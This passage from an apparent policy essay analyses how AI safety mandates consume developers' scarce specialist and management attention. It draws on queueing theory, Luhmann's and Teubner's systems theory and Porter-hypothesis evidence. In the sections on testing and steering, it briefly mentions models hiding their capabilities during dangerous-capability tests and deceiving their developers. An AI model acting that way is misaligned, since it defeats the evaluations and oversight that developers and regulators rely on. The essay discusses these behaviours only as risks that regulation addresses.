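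The salary of the person who writes a compliance report may be a small part of what the report costs a developer. Illinois requires officers and directors to see whistleblowers' disclosures every quarter, and a long report takes up the time of some of the company's highest-paid people. If a compliance office sends 100 researchers a questionnaire that takes each of them an hour a week, it uses the time of two and a half full-time researchers, however small the office is.

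Simon argued that a new department or computer system saves attention only if it takes in more information that other people used to receive than it sends out to them. *Information and Attention*, a blog post on the same essay, quotes the two ways Simon thought a system could do this: by receiving and storing material that others would otherwise have to handle, or by turning that material into something quicker to read. A compliance office meets Simon's condition if it answers a regulator from its own records, but not if it forwards each question to the research teams with a template attached.

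Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, built on Simon's earlier work to explain why companies act on some problems and ignore others. Decision-makers can focus on only a few issues at once, and which ones they focus on depends on their situation. The company's rules, resources and relationships determine that situation, for example by setting who attends which meeting and what is on the agenda. The location can also matter, since a committee that meets in a factory is more likely to discuss production than one that meets in a restaurant.

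In this account, a mandate affects a company by changing what its managers attend to. A quarterly deadline puts a subject on the agenda four times a year, leaving less time for other subjects. Ocasio also notes that practice reduces the attention a task needs, as when an experienced driver changes gear without thinking. A stable duty should therefore take less attention in its third year than in its first. Frequent rule changes would undo some of that learning.

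Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *Research Frontiers on the Attention-Based View of the Firm*, call Ocasio's approach influential in strategy research. The approach is a framework for explaining decisions, but it gives no figure for how many issues a management team can handle before its judgment suffers.

### Bottlenecks

When work passes through several stages, the slowest stage limits how much gets finished. Suppose a developer's engineers can prepare eight dangerous-capability tests a week, its spare chips can run twelve, and its specialists can judge the results of three. The company completes three tests a week. Adding chips or engineers would not change this, but if the specialists could judge a fourth test each week, output would rise by a third.

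The delay caused by an hour of compliance work therefore depends on who does it. A rule that takes a day from the engineers in this example delays nothing, because they have time to spare, but one that takes a day from all the specialists reduces that week's tests by a fifth. The bottleneck can also move. If the company trained enough specialists to judge nine tests a week, the engineers would become the limit at eight.

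A company is overloaded when added demands lower the quality or speed of its work because some scarce resource has run out. This can happen even when the company has a lot of slack on average, because idle staff don't help if they can't do the work that needs the scarce resource.

### Why overload comes suddenly

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows why a bottleneck can cope well for a long time and then fail after a small increase in work. Suppose a team can complete an average of 10 reviews a week. In the simplest model, the average time from the arrival of a request to the end of its review, in weeks, is

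average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

| Requests arriving per week | Share of capacity in use | Average time per request | Average number waiting or under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | a third of a week | 2.3 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks | 19 |

In every row, the review itself takes half a working day and the rest of the time is waiting. At 9.5 requests a week, the average request waits nine and a half working days before its review starts.

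To derive the formula, let r be the arrival rate divided by capacity. Over a long period, the number of requests in the system rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back, so the chance of finding n + 1 requests is r times the chance of finding n. This makes the average number of requests r / (1 − r). Dividing that average by the arrival rate gives the average time each request spends in the system.

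Randomness causes the waiting. If requests came at even intervals and each took exactly half a day, no queue would form until arrivals exceeded 10 a week. With random arrivals, the team has nothing to do on some days and too much on others, and it cannot save the idle hours for later. As the load approaches capacity, the team has fewer quiet days to catch up.

Suppose a new reporting duty takes 5 percent of the team's time, which lowers its capacity from 10 reviews a week to 9.5. If seven requests arrive each week, the average turnaround time rises from about 1.7 working days to two, which few people would notice. If nine arrive, it rises from one week to two. The duty takes the same number of hours in both cases, so a cost estimate based on hours would show no difference.

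The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution). It also assumes that the team handles one review at a time, in order of arrival, and never turns a request away. Capacity must exceed arrivals, because otherwise the backlog grows without limit and there is no average to calculate.

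Most of these assumptions don't hold for real teams. Requests at an AI developer probably bunch together before a release, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts. If every review took the same time, the average wait would be half as long, though it would still rise steeply near full capacity. Managers can also shorten the queue by postponing or refusing unimportant requests, which leaves that work undone.

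The table gives long-run averages, so a team running at 95 percent of capacity may take many months to build up a queue of 19. A small extra demand can cause overload, but the delay may appear slowly. A company could meet a new duty for the first two or three quarters and wrongly conclude that it had enough people.

### The scarce resources of an AI developer

Outsiders do not know how many people the leading developers employ on safety. The companies declined to give figures for the column in Mint, so its author asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That was a little over 3 percent of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

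Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages. It counted generously, including temporary safety fellows, people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and participants in bug bounties, who earn rewards for reporting security flaws. But public pages probably leave out some staff whose work is relevant. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low, and the column calls it rough.

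OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that Glass.ai's counts of safety staff were too low, but none offered other figures. xAI did not respond. Anthropic said that its count of 119 "materially understates" the number of staff whose daily job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, because safety work is spread across its main teams. This is plausible, since a researcher who spends half the week training a model to refuse dangerous requests might not appear in a search for safety staff. Without figures from Anthropic, outsiders cannot tell how much difference this makes. In November 2026, Anthropic moved more than 100 people to safety-related work, nearly as many as Glass.ai's total count for the company.

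Even an accurate total would be a poor measure of capacity. It would combine people who secure computer systems with people who study users' mental health, and most of them could not do each other's jobs. Probably only a small fraction of the 373 can judge whether a test shows that a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

These specialists are the most likely bottleneck. They need to understand both the weapon and the model, because a poor result may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to bring it out. Cohen and Levinthal argue that different kinds of knowledge must to some degree exist "in the same minds". That applies directly to these specialists, so a virologist and a machine-learning engineer in separate departments are a weak substitute for one person who understands both fields.

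Security engineers are easier to recruit because banks and software companies train them too, although newcomers still have to learn the developer's systems. But security incidents arrive without warning, and a team that is always busy with planned work has nobody free to respond to an attack. A security team therefore needs more capacity than its average workload requires.

Computing power is the easiest of these resources to buy, and a company can divide it among teams as it likes. But it takes time to install and is useless without people who can plan experiments and interpret the results. OpenAI promised in 2023 to use 20 percent of its computing power for safety research under a new team, but dissolved the team within a year, according to Mint.

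Leaders' time is the hardest kind of capacity to increase, because few people have the authority to stop a training run. Safety laws add to the demands on their time by making senior people responsible for compliance. In the queueing model, even a short new agenda item would considerably lengthen delays for managers already working at 95 percent of capacity.

### Whether AI can enlarge capacity

AI systems already write code and draft documents, so they might do much of the compliance work too. Marino and Lane argue that companies will have no other choice. An AI product may combine dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, and developers keep changing it. An assessment by human experts may therefore be out of date by the time they finish it.

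Marino and Lane propose software in two parts. An "Inspector" checks current information about the product against the law and identifies each defect, such as training data with too many errors. A "Mechanic" then repairs the defect, perhaps by filtering the data or retraining the model, and the process repeats until the Inspector finds no defects. Marino and Lane expect this to cost less than human compliance work and to correct many violations before they cause harm.

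The proposal is a design with a suggested benchmark, so it does not yet show that such software works. The Inspector would need complete and up-to-date information on everything the law covers, including material from suppliers whose claims are hard to verify. It would also have to avoid passing a product that breaks the law, because the Mechanic would then not repair the fault. Marino and Lane concede that the process would lose some of its speed if a person had to test or deploy the repaired product.

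At a frontier developer, software could probably take over much of the routine disclosure work, such as tracking the different deadlines for incident reports or keeping two safety documents consistent. Judgment is harder to automate, and managers will want a person to decide, for example, whether a model's deception is serious enough to report to New York. Simon's test also applies to monitoring software. If the software sends experts thousands of alerts to check, it takes more of their attention than it saves.

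Automating one stage of the work can also leave total output limited by a slower stage. If AI let the engineers in the earlier example prepare 12 tests a week instead of eight, the specialists could still judge only three, so the company would complete no more tests than before.

A developer could reduce this problem by using AI to check work as well as produce it. For ordinary code, this may increase the amount of work that can be reviewed, since automatic tests can catch many of the AI reviewer's mistakes. Dangerous-capability tests are harder for AI to check, because they sometimes have to establish whether a model is hiding what it can do. A second model trained in a similar way might have the same fault or fail to recognise it. Someone would have to verify the second model's judgments, which would take time from the specialists the company was trying to relieve.

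## Why outside rules steer a company only indirectly

A developer with enough specialists and time to comply with a rule may still respond in a way that lawmakers did not want. Systems theory, the study of how connected parts keep themselves going and affect one another, offers an explanation. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) used it to argue that a government can disturb a company but cannot decide how the company interprets the disturbance.

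The theory is abstract and has serious critics. It is easier to judge when applied to a single duty. Suppose a new law requires a developer to assess whether its models pose a catastrophic risk and to publish its method.

### Requisite variety

The oldest part of the theory, the law of requisite variety, doesn't depend on sociology. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set it out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety is the number of different states something can be in. Ashby used "regulator" for anything that responds to disturbances to keep outcomes steady, such as a thermostat or a pilot.

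Suppose a room can be anywhere from 0 to 11 degrees too warm, in whole degrees, which makes 12 kinds of disturbance. If the cooling system has three settings, the operator has to use at least one of them for four or more of the 12. Each setting always removes the same number of degrees, so those four cases leave the room at four different temperatures. However cleverly the operator chooses, there will be at least four outcomes. In general,

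number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

| Cooling available | Fewest outcomes possible | How far the room can be above its target |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 degrees | 4 | 0, 3, 6 or 9 degrees |
| 0, 4 or 8 degrees | 4 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees |
| Any whole number from 0 to 11 | 1 | 0 degrees |

Ashby summarised his law of requisite variety as "only variety can destroy variety". But the law is about the number of possible outcomes, not how bad they are, so a regulator with few responses can still do well if it has the right ones. For example, cooling settings of 0, 4 and 8 degrees leave as many possible outcomes as settings of 0, 1 and 2, but with the first set the room never ends up more than three degrees too warm.

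The formula also assumes that a response has a different result for each disturbance, but some responses have the same result for several. Shutting down a model, for example, ends its part in both a cyberattack and a weapons project. If each of the three responses could bring two disturbances to the same outcome, the minimum would fall from four to two. Blunt measures are therefore attractive to an authority that knows little about a technology, although a shutdown also ends everything useful the model was doing.

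A state agency that wanted to control catastrophic risk more precisely would need many responses and have to know when to use each. A model that helps with a pathogen needs a different remedy from one that deceives its developer. The agency could hire more experts, or it could leave the choice to the developer, as a duty to assess risk does. The developer's staff can already retrain a model, filter its output or restrict who uses it.

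The developer can respond in more ways than the regulator can, but it may use them to protect outcomes of its own that it wants to keep steady, such as its release dates.

### Operational closure

Luhmann thought that modern society consists of specialised systems, such as law, politics, the economy and science, and has no centre. Each system sorts events by its own distinction, which is between legal and illegal in law, paying and not paying in the economy, and true and untrue in science.

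Operational closure means that each system builds its operations only on its own earlier operations. In *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, Gunther Teubner (1984) illustrates this with law. A court's decision is valid because it follows a rule, and the rule is valid because courts apply it. A judge may have political or religious reasons for a decision but has to justify it with legal ones. This self-production is called autopoiesis, a term biologists introduced for living things. According to *A Purified Sociology of Law*, Luhmann had earlier described systems mainly by their inputs and outputs.

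Outside events can still affect a closed system. *Irritation Design* (Mölders, 2021) quotes Luhmann's example of fish dying in a polluted river, which has no social effect until people communicate about it. Even then, politicians respond with rhetoric, businesses with higher prices and scientists with research projects. Luhmann calls the outside event an "irritation", which becomes information only when a system translates it into its own terms.

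A company is an organisation, which may deal with law, science and the economy in one day. In *Organisation and Function*, Roth and Valentinov (2026) follow Luhmann in describing an organisation as a chain of decisions, each building on earlier ones. The earlier decisions that guide later ones are its "decision premises". They settle who belongs to the organisation, who may decide, who communicates with whom, and what counts as a correct decision. Culture also guides decisions, but nobody can change it simply by deciding to.

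Many premises are if-then rules. Roth and Valentinov imagine a hospital whose rule is "if illness, then treatment", and a for-profit clinic whose rule is "if payment, then treatment".

Suppose a developer's rule is to release a model once it outperforms the previous one, and a statute then requires the developer to assess each model's risks and publish the assessment. The statute cannot rewrite the developer's rule, so managers have to decide what to change. They could decide to hold back a model if a test shows that it gives expert-level help with a pathogen, or they could decide only that someone will publish an assessment whenever the company releases a model. Either rule might satisfy the statute, but only the first lets the test result affect the release.

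### Steering as reducing a difference

Mölders reports that Luhmann defined steering as an "attempt to reduce the difference". A government compares how things are with how it wants them to be, and acts to bring the two closer.

The risk-assessment duty is meant to bring catastrophic risk down to a level the public would accept, but officials cannot directly observe either the present level or the acceptable one. They can see which developers have published an assessment, and they can get every developer to publish one. Meanwhile, the risk might fall, stay the same or rise.

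Luhmann thought that political measures mostly work by changing how attractive a company finds its existing options. A charge on pollution, for example, makes a cleaner process relatively cheap, and the company adopts it for business reasons. Politicians can then take credit for cleaner air, and the company can advertise itself as green. Luhmann added that environmental rules could also bankrupt some companies.

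By this reasoning, the effect of a penalty depends on what the developer would give up by complying. A $1 million fine is unlikely to outweigh a month's sales of a leading model. New York's ban on working without a current disclosure statement is a stronger threat, but it gives developers much more reason to file a statement than to make a careful assessment.

### Three ways regulation can fail

In a 1986 book chapter, Teubner described what can happen when a rule doesn't fit the system it is supposed to change. The chapter has the same title as his working paper *After legal instrumentalism?* (1984). The criminology wiki Krimpedia quotes the main passages in English on its page *Trilema regulatório*.

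The regulated field may ignore the rule, in which case the law, in Teubner's words, "creates no change". A developer could give the risk assessment to a compliance writer and release its models as it would have anyway. Organisational researchers call this gap between procedure and practice decoupling.

Teubner calls the opposite problem "over-legalization", where the rule affects the field's internal workings "so strongly that their self-production is endangered". He links this to "colonization", the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's word for the spread of legal rules into schools and families. Erhard Blankenburg (1984), in *The Poverty of Evolutionism*, explains that Habermas worried about what happens to personal care when help for the needy becomes a legal claim.

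The assessment could cause over-legalization at an AI developer by using up the time of the specialists it depended on. Over-legalization could also happen at a company with plenty of specialists. If researchers expect lawyers to read every message about a worrying test result as an admission, they may stop writing such messages, and the company would then know less about its models than it did before the law.

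Teubner called the remaining failure the "over-socialization" of law. The regulated field stays intact, but politics or the field itself has "captured" the law, which loses its coherence. If an agency had no way to judge catastrophic risk and adopted each developer's threshold as the legal standard, the same model could be lawful at one company and unlawful at another. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk would no longer determine which models are lawful.

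Teubner argues that cases would no longer be decided by the law's own standards. This is broader than regulatory capture in the usual sense, because it could happen even if the agency in this example were honest and the developers had asked for nothing.

A successful rule has to change what the company does without damaging the company's ability to work or the law's ability to treat like cases alike. These three conditions are a useful checklist, but they don't show how often each condition fails or how much damage a company can absorb before its "self-production" is in danger.

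### Reflexive law and management-based regulation

Teubner's remedy, which he proposed in 1983, was reflexive law. His paper *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* starts from two kinds of law that the sociologist Max Weber had distinguished. Formal law sets general rules within which people pursue their own ends, as much of contract law does. Substantive law aims at a particular result, such as cleaner air. Reflexive law instead sets up and corrects "democratic self-regulatory mechanisms" and leaves the result to the people who take part in them.

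One of Teubner's examples is collective bargaining. The law shapes who may bargain and with what powers, but it affects wages only indirectly.

He objected to most substantive law because it assumes that a legislature's goal leads directly to a legal programme, which changes behaviour and so achieves the goal. If systems are closed, the law can only prompt a company to regulate itself, and the company controls how it responds.

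Teubner borrowed the idea of the "black box" from cybernetics to explain how such a law could still work. An observer can see a black box's inputs and outputs but not its inner workings. A regulator and a developer are black boxes to each other, but they can still learn to predict one another if they deal with each other often enough.

Through the European Commission's technical compliance dialogues, officials might learn over many meetings which questions lead a developer to improve its tests, without ever understanding how the company decides. This method depends on repetition, which is a serious weakness for catastrophic risk. Officials can read many assessments, but learning by repetition which ones were accurate would require many catastrophes.

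In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described a practical approach related to reflexive law. Management-based regulation requires companies to plan by identifying their own hazards, choosing controls and writing internal rules that serve a public goal. The government does not tell them which technology to use or set the results they must achieve. Under food safety rules of this type, a producer has to work out where contamination could occur and how to prevent it there.

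Coglianese and Lazer argued that this approach suits industries where companies differ too much for one technology to work for all of them and the government cannot easily measure results. Catastrophic risk from AI is hard to measure. The differences between companies are a weaker reason for the approach, because there are few frontier developers and they use broadly similar methods. But those methods change so fast that a test written into a statute could be useless within a year or two, which is another reason to leave the planning to the companies.

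The case for management-based regulation rests on the fact that companies usually know more about their own hazards than officials do. Someone could therefore reject Luhmann's idea of operational closure and still support a law of this kind.

### Is SB 53 reflexive law?

The central duty in California's SB 53 is management-based. A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it, but it sets its own risk thresholds. The act also includes an ordinary rule, the duty to report critical safety incidents, which applies in the same way to every developer.

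Whistleblower protection is reflexive in a less obvious way. It makes it safer for employees to report concerns, and so changes who communicates with whom, which is one of the decision premises that Roth and Valentinov describe. The company still decides for itself what to conclude about any risk.

Teubner might still not call SB 53 reflexive law. When Blankenburg treated reflexive law as more or less any law about procedure, Teubner called this reading superficial. He wanted law that takes account of how the regulated system works. SB 53 does this to some extent, because it builds on frameworks that several developers had already written themselves.

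The act does much less to make self-regulation democratic. A developer can set its thresholds without consulting its staff, its users or anyone who would suffer if the thresholds were wrong. The public can read the framework and complain about it, but can't negotiate its terms or refuse to sign it, as a union can in collective bargaining.

A law that holds companies to their own plans also gives them a reason to promise little. Illinois's yearly audit makes it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but an auditor checking compliance with a vague one may find nothing wrong.

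It also matters whether the state learns anything. *Law after the welfare state* contrasts the early hopes for reflexive law, which was supposed to make legal intervention more responsive and able to learn, with a later approach that mainly limits what regulation does. SB 53 could develop in either direction. Under the act, California's Department of Technology recommends updates to some of the act's definitions every year, which gives the state a modest way to learn. If the legislature ignores the recommendations and nobody studies the frameworks, the law will have limited the state's role and the state will have learned little.

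### Whether procedure replaces detailed rules

In 1983 Teubner suggested that reflexive law might become the dominant form of law. Blankenburg thought there was no such evolution. He saw legal history as more like a cycle, in which lawyers make the law more formal and then return to substantive standards. New forms of law usually add to the old ones without replacing them.

Blankenburg also denied that reflexive law was new. The Prussian legal code that Frederick the Great ordered in 1780 left much of the regulation of rural life to the landowning gentry and reinforced the privileges of the guilds. According to Blankenburg, it met Teubner's criteria for reflexive law exactly.

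Blankenburg argued that Teubner had the history of collective bargaining backwards. Workers forced employers to negotiate through strikes and boycotts, often illegally, and the law came later to contain the conflict. When a British government tried to regulate industrial relations by statute in the early 1970s, the unions boycotted the new procedures, and the next government repealed the statute in 1974.

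Blankenburg's evidence on German labour courts is closer to the situation of an AI developer. Lawmakers wanted the courts to prevent unjust dismissals, but most cases came from people who had already lost their jobs, and the remedies were usually financial. At least in larger firms, the threat of a lawsuit did help to enforce labour law and encouraged more detailed internal rules. A duty to assess risk could similarly produce a great deal of new internal procedure, with an uncertain effect on the original aim.

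Blankenburg expected procedural laws to produce further regulation because they give people new decisions to contest in court, and because lower-level bodies write their own rules wherever they are given discretion. He thought people would respond to too much regulation by avoiding the law.

Teubner replied that by evolution he had meant variation and selection with no guaranteed direction, not a fixed series of stages leading upwards. He also expected the amount of law to keep growing, and hoped only that its character would change. The summary of a later volume, *Juridification of Social Spheres* (Teubner, 1987), likewise describes the spread of law as mainly a change in its structure and only secondarily as growth. In these replies, Teubner gave up much of what Blankenburg had attacked.

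American AI law fits Blankenburg's view fairly well so far. California required frameworks, Illinois then added audits, and a California panel has since recommended mandatory tests. A year or so is little time to judge a trend, but states have been adding procedures, and none has adopted a procedure in order to remove an existing safety rule.

### Closure or politics

Luhmann sometimes mocked the idea of political steering, and once compared economic policy to a rain dance. Mayntz and Scharpf (2005), two German social scientists who had spent decades studying government programmes, replied in *Politische Steuerung* with a joke about a Baptist who is asked whether he believes in infant baptism and says he has seen it done, implying that they had seen political steering happen.

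Mayntz and Scharpf had seen some programmes achieve their aims and others fail, and they explained the differences by the institutions and people involved. During the economic crisis of the 1970s, for instance, some countries kept full employment with fairly stable prices, while others had mass unemployment and rising inflation. Mayntz found that resistance to German health policy came mostly from organised groups with the power to block reform, and only to a lesser degree from the health system's closure to outside influence.

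They also pointed to evidence that systems can understand each other. Research had found that financial incentives influence companies much more when the government also runs a persuasion campaign. If a company could register only costs and payments, the persuasion should have made little difference.

Mayntz and Scharpf conceded that governments steered their economies less precisely in 2005 than they had 30 years before. But they blamed most of this loss of control on political decisions to remove capital controls and trade barriers, which let companies move production elsewhere without losing their home market. International bodies did not make up for the lost control, partly because their members wanted different things.

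Their explanation fits some of the weaknesses of AI law better than Luhmann's does. The EU's rules for high-risk systems start later than planned because lawmakers voted to postpone them. If SB 53's penalties prove too small to influence anyone, the simplest reason will be that the legislature capped them at $1 million. In both cases a different political decision could have made the law stronger.

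Closure is more helpful for explaining why two developers with the same duty and the same possible fine might act quite differently. Mayntz and Scharpf accept that research on actors can underestimate how far people think in the terms of their own field, and see much to gain from combining the two approaches.

### Whether the theory can be tested

A theory of closed systems can easily explain any outcome. If a developer changes its release process after a new law, a theorist can say the law irritated it productively, and if nothing changes, that the developer was closed to the law. Mayntz and Scharpf see a similar problem in Luhmann's theory, because he could treat every successful programme as chance variation of no interest to general theory.

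In 1984, Teubner wrote that the theory could not yet claim to be fruitful and that he would use it as a "strictly heuristic device", a source of questions and hypotheses. In *How the Law Thinks*, he defended its difficult language, arguing that ordinary words cannot express what the theory describes. That may excuse the style, but the theory is still hard to test.

Roth and Valentinov's version has the same weakness in places. They argue that organisations adapt to outside demands without changing their basic function in society, which is to turn open questions into choices that somebody can make. They think this is why pressure to solve problems such as climate change so often leads to superficial reform. But every organisation makes choices, so a developer that halved the risk from its models because of a new law would still have the same function. The claim therefore cannot help anyone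 judge the law.

The theory's claim about decision premises is easier to check. Suppose two developers receive the same duty to assess risk. One makes a satisfactory result a condition of release, while the other only adds a document to its release checklist. The theory implies that the duty will affect releases at the first company and not at the second. If releases changed just as much at both, the cause would have to be something other than the formal premises, such as public pressure or a worried chief executive.

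This comparison would require seeing the companies' internal rules and some of their release decisions. Illinois's auditors may be able to see both, since they will have access to unredacted material. Comparing two companies would prove little, but even a few such cases would test the theory more strictly than most of its literature has.

### Making a rule hard to ignore

Even if outsiders can only irritate a company, some irritations work better than others. Mölders uses the term "irritation design" for trying to make a message hard to dismiss. Lawmakers do this, but so do journalists, campaigners and trade unions, and Mölders notes that Teubner came to see such pressure as in no way inferior to legal sanctions.

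Part of the design is putting the message in terms the recipient can use. Mölders cites the journalist Julia Angwin, who advises people trying to persuade legislators to turn big data into "small data", meaning concrete evidence of wrongdoing. A regulator could do something similar by asking a developer what test result would have made it stop the release. Researchers can answer that from their own tests, whereas a request for assurance that the model is safe will probably go to a lawyer.

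A message's effect also depends on who receives it and whom they trust. Mölders suggests finding out where the recipients look for information when they are unsure. For one legislator, that might be a small local newspaper. For a research manager at an AI company, it might be an outside evaluator whose work the manager already respects, so the same finding could have more effect coming from METR than from a state agency.

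The other main element is when a developer has to report. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Staff therefore have to prepare the report while managers can still change their decision, although the public may not see it until the model is out. New York requires quarterly summaries. That schedule is reasonable for risks from internal use, which continue all year, but a summary could easily arrive a week after the decision it should have informed.

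Mölders argues conceptually, with illustrations, and doesn't measure how much difference a well-designed message makes. He also says that the ability to design such messages is unevenly distributed and depends on organisation as well as on money and power. A developer may well be better at getting a legislature's attention than the legislature is at getting the developer's.

Many groups are also now trying to influence one another at once, and each expects the others to do so, which could leave everything much as it was. Inside a company, messages that are hard to ignore compete for the attention of the same few managers, so a well-designed request from one regulator might displace a badly designed request from another, or a warning from one of the company's own engineers.

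## When a mandate strengthens the work

A rule that takes up managers' attention leaves less for other things, but it may still improve the company's work. Economists have studied this possibility in factories for decades. They have fairly good evidence that safety inspections and compulsory planning can reduce harm, but much weaker evidence for the more popular claim that strict rules pay for themselves.

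### How a requirement can help

Managers often put off work they know is worth doing. A forcing function is a requirement that makes them finish it. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) describes a model in which a manager gives too much weight to the present and so keeps postponing an improvement that takes effort now but brings benefits later.

Suppose that tidying up a developer's test records would take 10 units of effort this quarter and save 15 the next, and that the research manager counts anything in the future at half its value. The manager values the saving at 7.5, so doing the work now looks like a loss of 2.5. Planning to do it next quarter looks like a gain of 2.5, half of the 5 units it would save overall. Next quarter the manager faces the same choice and postpones the work again. A fine of more than 10 units, payable next quarter if the work is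 late, makes starting now the better option for the manager. The company then gains 5 units and never pays the fine.

A legal requirement can also settle recurring arguments between departments, such as when a safety team wants another week of tests and a product team wants to release. A law can also change who within a company is responsible for these decisions. After the United States let power companies trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide, responsibility for compliance moved from engineers and chemists to senior executives such as financial vice presidents. Ambec and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies then became more likely to take opportunities to cut costs.

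Gathering scattered knowledge can be useful in itself. *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) mentions a chemical producer that thought it had 40 waste streams until an audit found 497. That company hired the auditors itself, but a legal duty to make an inventory could have the same result. At an AI developer, each team may know how it uses an unreleased model while nobody knows how many teams use it or what they allow it to do. New York's quarterly summary of internal risks gives someone a reason to find out.

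Some of the skills a company develops to comply with regulation are useful elsewhere. When new rules banned the ozone-damaging chemicals that Raytheon used to clean circuit boards, its scientists at first thought they could not do without them. They eventually switched to a reusable cleaning agent that lowered costs and improved average product quality. Porter and van der Linde also cite a study of 10 circuit-board makers in which pollution-control staff had started 13 of 33 major process changes. Of those 13 changes, 12 cut costs and eight improved quality. Similarly, a system that engineers build to catch dangerous behaviour by an AI agent might also catch ordinary mistakes.

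A rule that binds everyone also protects careful companies from rivals that would otherwise save money by being careless. It may help research too. Ambec and colleagues describe a model in which companies invest too little in new technology because competitors can learn from it without paying. Similarly, a better test for hidden capabilities would help every developer once its inventor published it, so each developer has some reason to wait for another to do the work. Requiring them all to improve their tests could leave them all better off.

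### The Porter hypothesis

Michael Porter, a business professor at Harvard, combined several of these ideas in a short essay in 1991. Four years later he and Claas van der Linde set out the full argument, which has five main premises:

1. Companies do not always make the best choices, because they have incomplete information and limited attention, and because what is good for a manager may not be good for the company.
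2. Pollution is usually a sign that a company is wasting materials or energy, so reducing it often saves money.
3. A rule can draw managers' attention to this waste and put them under pressure to deal with it.
4. If the rule is strict but leaves the method to the company, engineers will redesign the process instead of just treating the waste that comes out of it.
5. The savings from the redesign, which Porter and van der Linde call "innovation offsets", can cover part of the cost of compliance or even exceed it.

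The fourth premise implies that a stricter rule may cost less than a lax one. A company can meet a lax rule by adding a filter, which costs money and brings no other benefit. The jewellery maker Robbins had to do more because it was breaking its discharge permits and faced closure, so it installed a system that purified and reused its water. The system cost $220,000, compared with about $500,000 for a conventional treatment plant, and saved more than $115,000 a year. The cleaner water also improved the plating.

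Researchers later divided the hypothesis into three forms that they could test separately. The weak form is that well-designed regulation prompts innovation, which may or may not be worth its cost. A company may invent a better filter only because the law has made pollution expensive. The strong form is that the gain often exceeds the whole cost of complying, so the company ends up more competitive. The narrow form is that flexible rules prompt more innovation than rules that prescribe a technology. Most economists already believed this, so the controversy was about the strong form.

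### The objection from profit

Economists often argue that a company that wants profit should already have made any profitable improvement. Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, argued that savings that offset the cost of regulation do occur, but only in special cases, and that they are tiny compared with the costs. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they compared $102 billion of American spending on pollution control in 1992 with estimated offsets of less than $2 billion.

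Porter and van der Linde replied that managers have too many possible improvements to look at them all. Their best example is Green Lights, a programme in which companies promised to examine their electricity use and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave them advice. Nearly 80 percent of the reported lighting projects paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not carried them out before joining. This is good evidence that companies had missed profitable improvements, but weaker evidence for mandates, because Green Lights was voluntary and the companies that joined may have been those with the most to gain.

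Their other evidence has a similar problem. In a study of 29 chemical plants, only one of 181 changes to reduce waste raised costs. But the plants had chosen to make these changes, and they cited the cost of waste disposal as a reason more often than regulation. Porter and van der Linde admit that no list of cases can replace careful testing across many industries.

Their claim that forecasts of compliance costs tend to be too high is better supported, partly because the industries that oppose a rule often supply the figures. The pulp and paper industry predicted that compliance would cost $16.40 a ton, but it cost between $4.00 and $5.50. This is a reason to be sceptical when AI developers predict what a law will cost them. It does not support the strong form, however, because a rule that costs companies a third of what they predicted is still an expense.

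Some critics accepted that regulation prompts innovation but thought it crowds out better projects. Porter and van der Linde answered that environmental investment was small, about 3 percent of capital spending in most American industries in 1991. That answer covers money but not the time of scarce specialists, which a mandate can use up without adding much to spending.

### Tests of the hypothesis

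The weak form has held up fairly well. In one early study that Ambec and colleagues review, a 1 percent rise in the cost of pollution control was associated with a 0.15 percent rise in research spending. It found no clear effect on the total number of patents, but several other studies found that regulation led to more environmental patents. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 58 papers, found that environmental regulation generally had a positive effect on green innovation.

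The strong form has done worse in empirical tests. The most complete test that Ambec and colleagues describe used a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries. Companies that thought their regulation was strict innovated more, and this innovation improved their business performance. But the regulation also harmed performance directly, and the gain from innovation offset only part of that harm.

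Most such studies compare regulation and productivity in the same year, before an innovation has had time to raise productivity. A study of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec also looked at later years. Stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year and raised it slightly in the second, and the gains in the third and fourth years more than made up for the early loss. Ambec and colleagues knew of no other study that had followed the effect for so long, so it is hard to know how general this pattern is.

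Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common in studies of states, regions or countries than in studies of companies or industries, which Cohen and Tubb consider consistent with the strong form of the Porter hypothesis.

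A country could gain in this way without any benefit to the companies that had to comply. The OECD points out that some companies may close because they cannot cope with a new rule, and production may then shift to more productive ones. That would raise average productivity, but it would not reassure a developer unsure whether it can afford to comply. The OECD calls the evidence on the hypothesis inconclusive so far.

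An insignificant result doesn't prove that regulation has no effect, and few studies separate well-designed rules from bad ones. Even so, lawmakers should not count on a mandate paying for itself. A safety rule that doesn't pay for itself can still be worthwhile if it prevents enough harm, which productivity studies don't measure.

### Inspections that reduced injuries

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) measured how workplace inspections in California affected both injuries and costs. From 1996 to 2006 the state's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. The study compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. The companies were small, averaging 34 employees, and made things such as metal parts, wood products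 and food.

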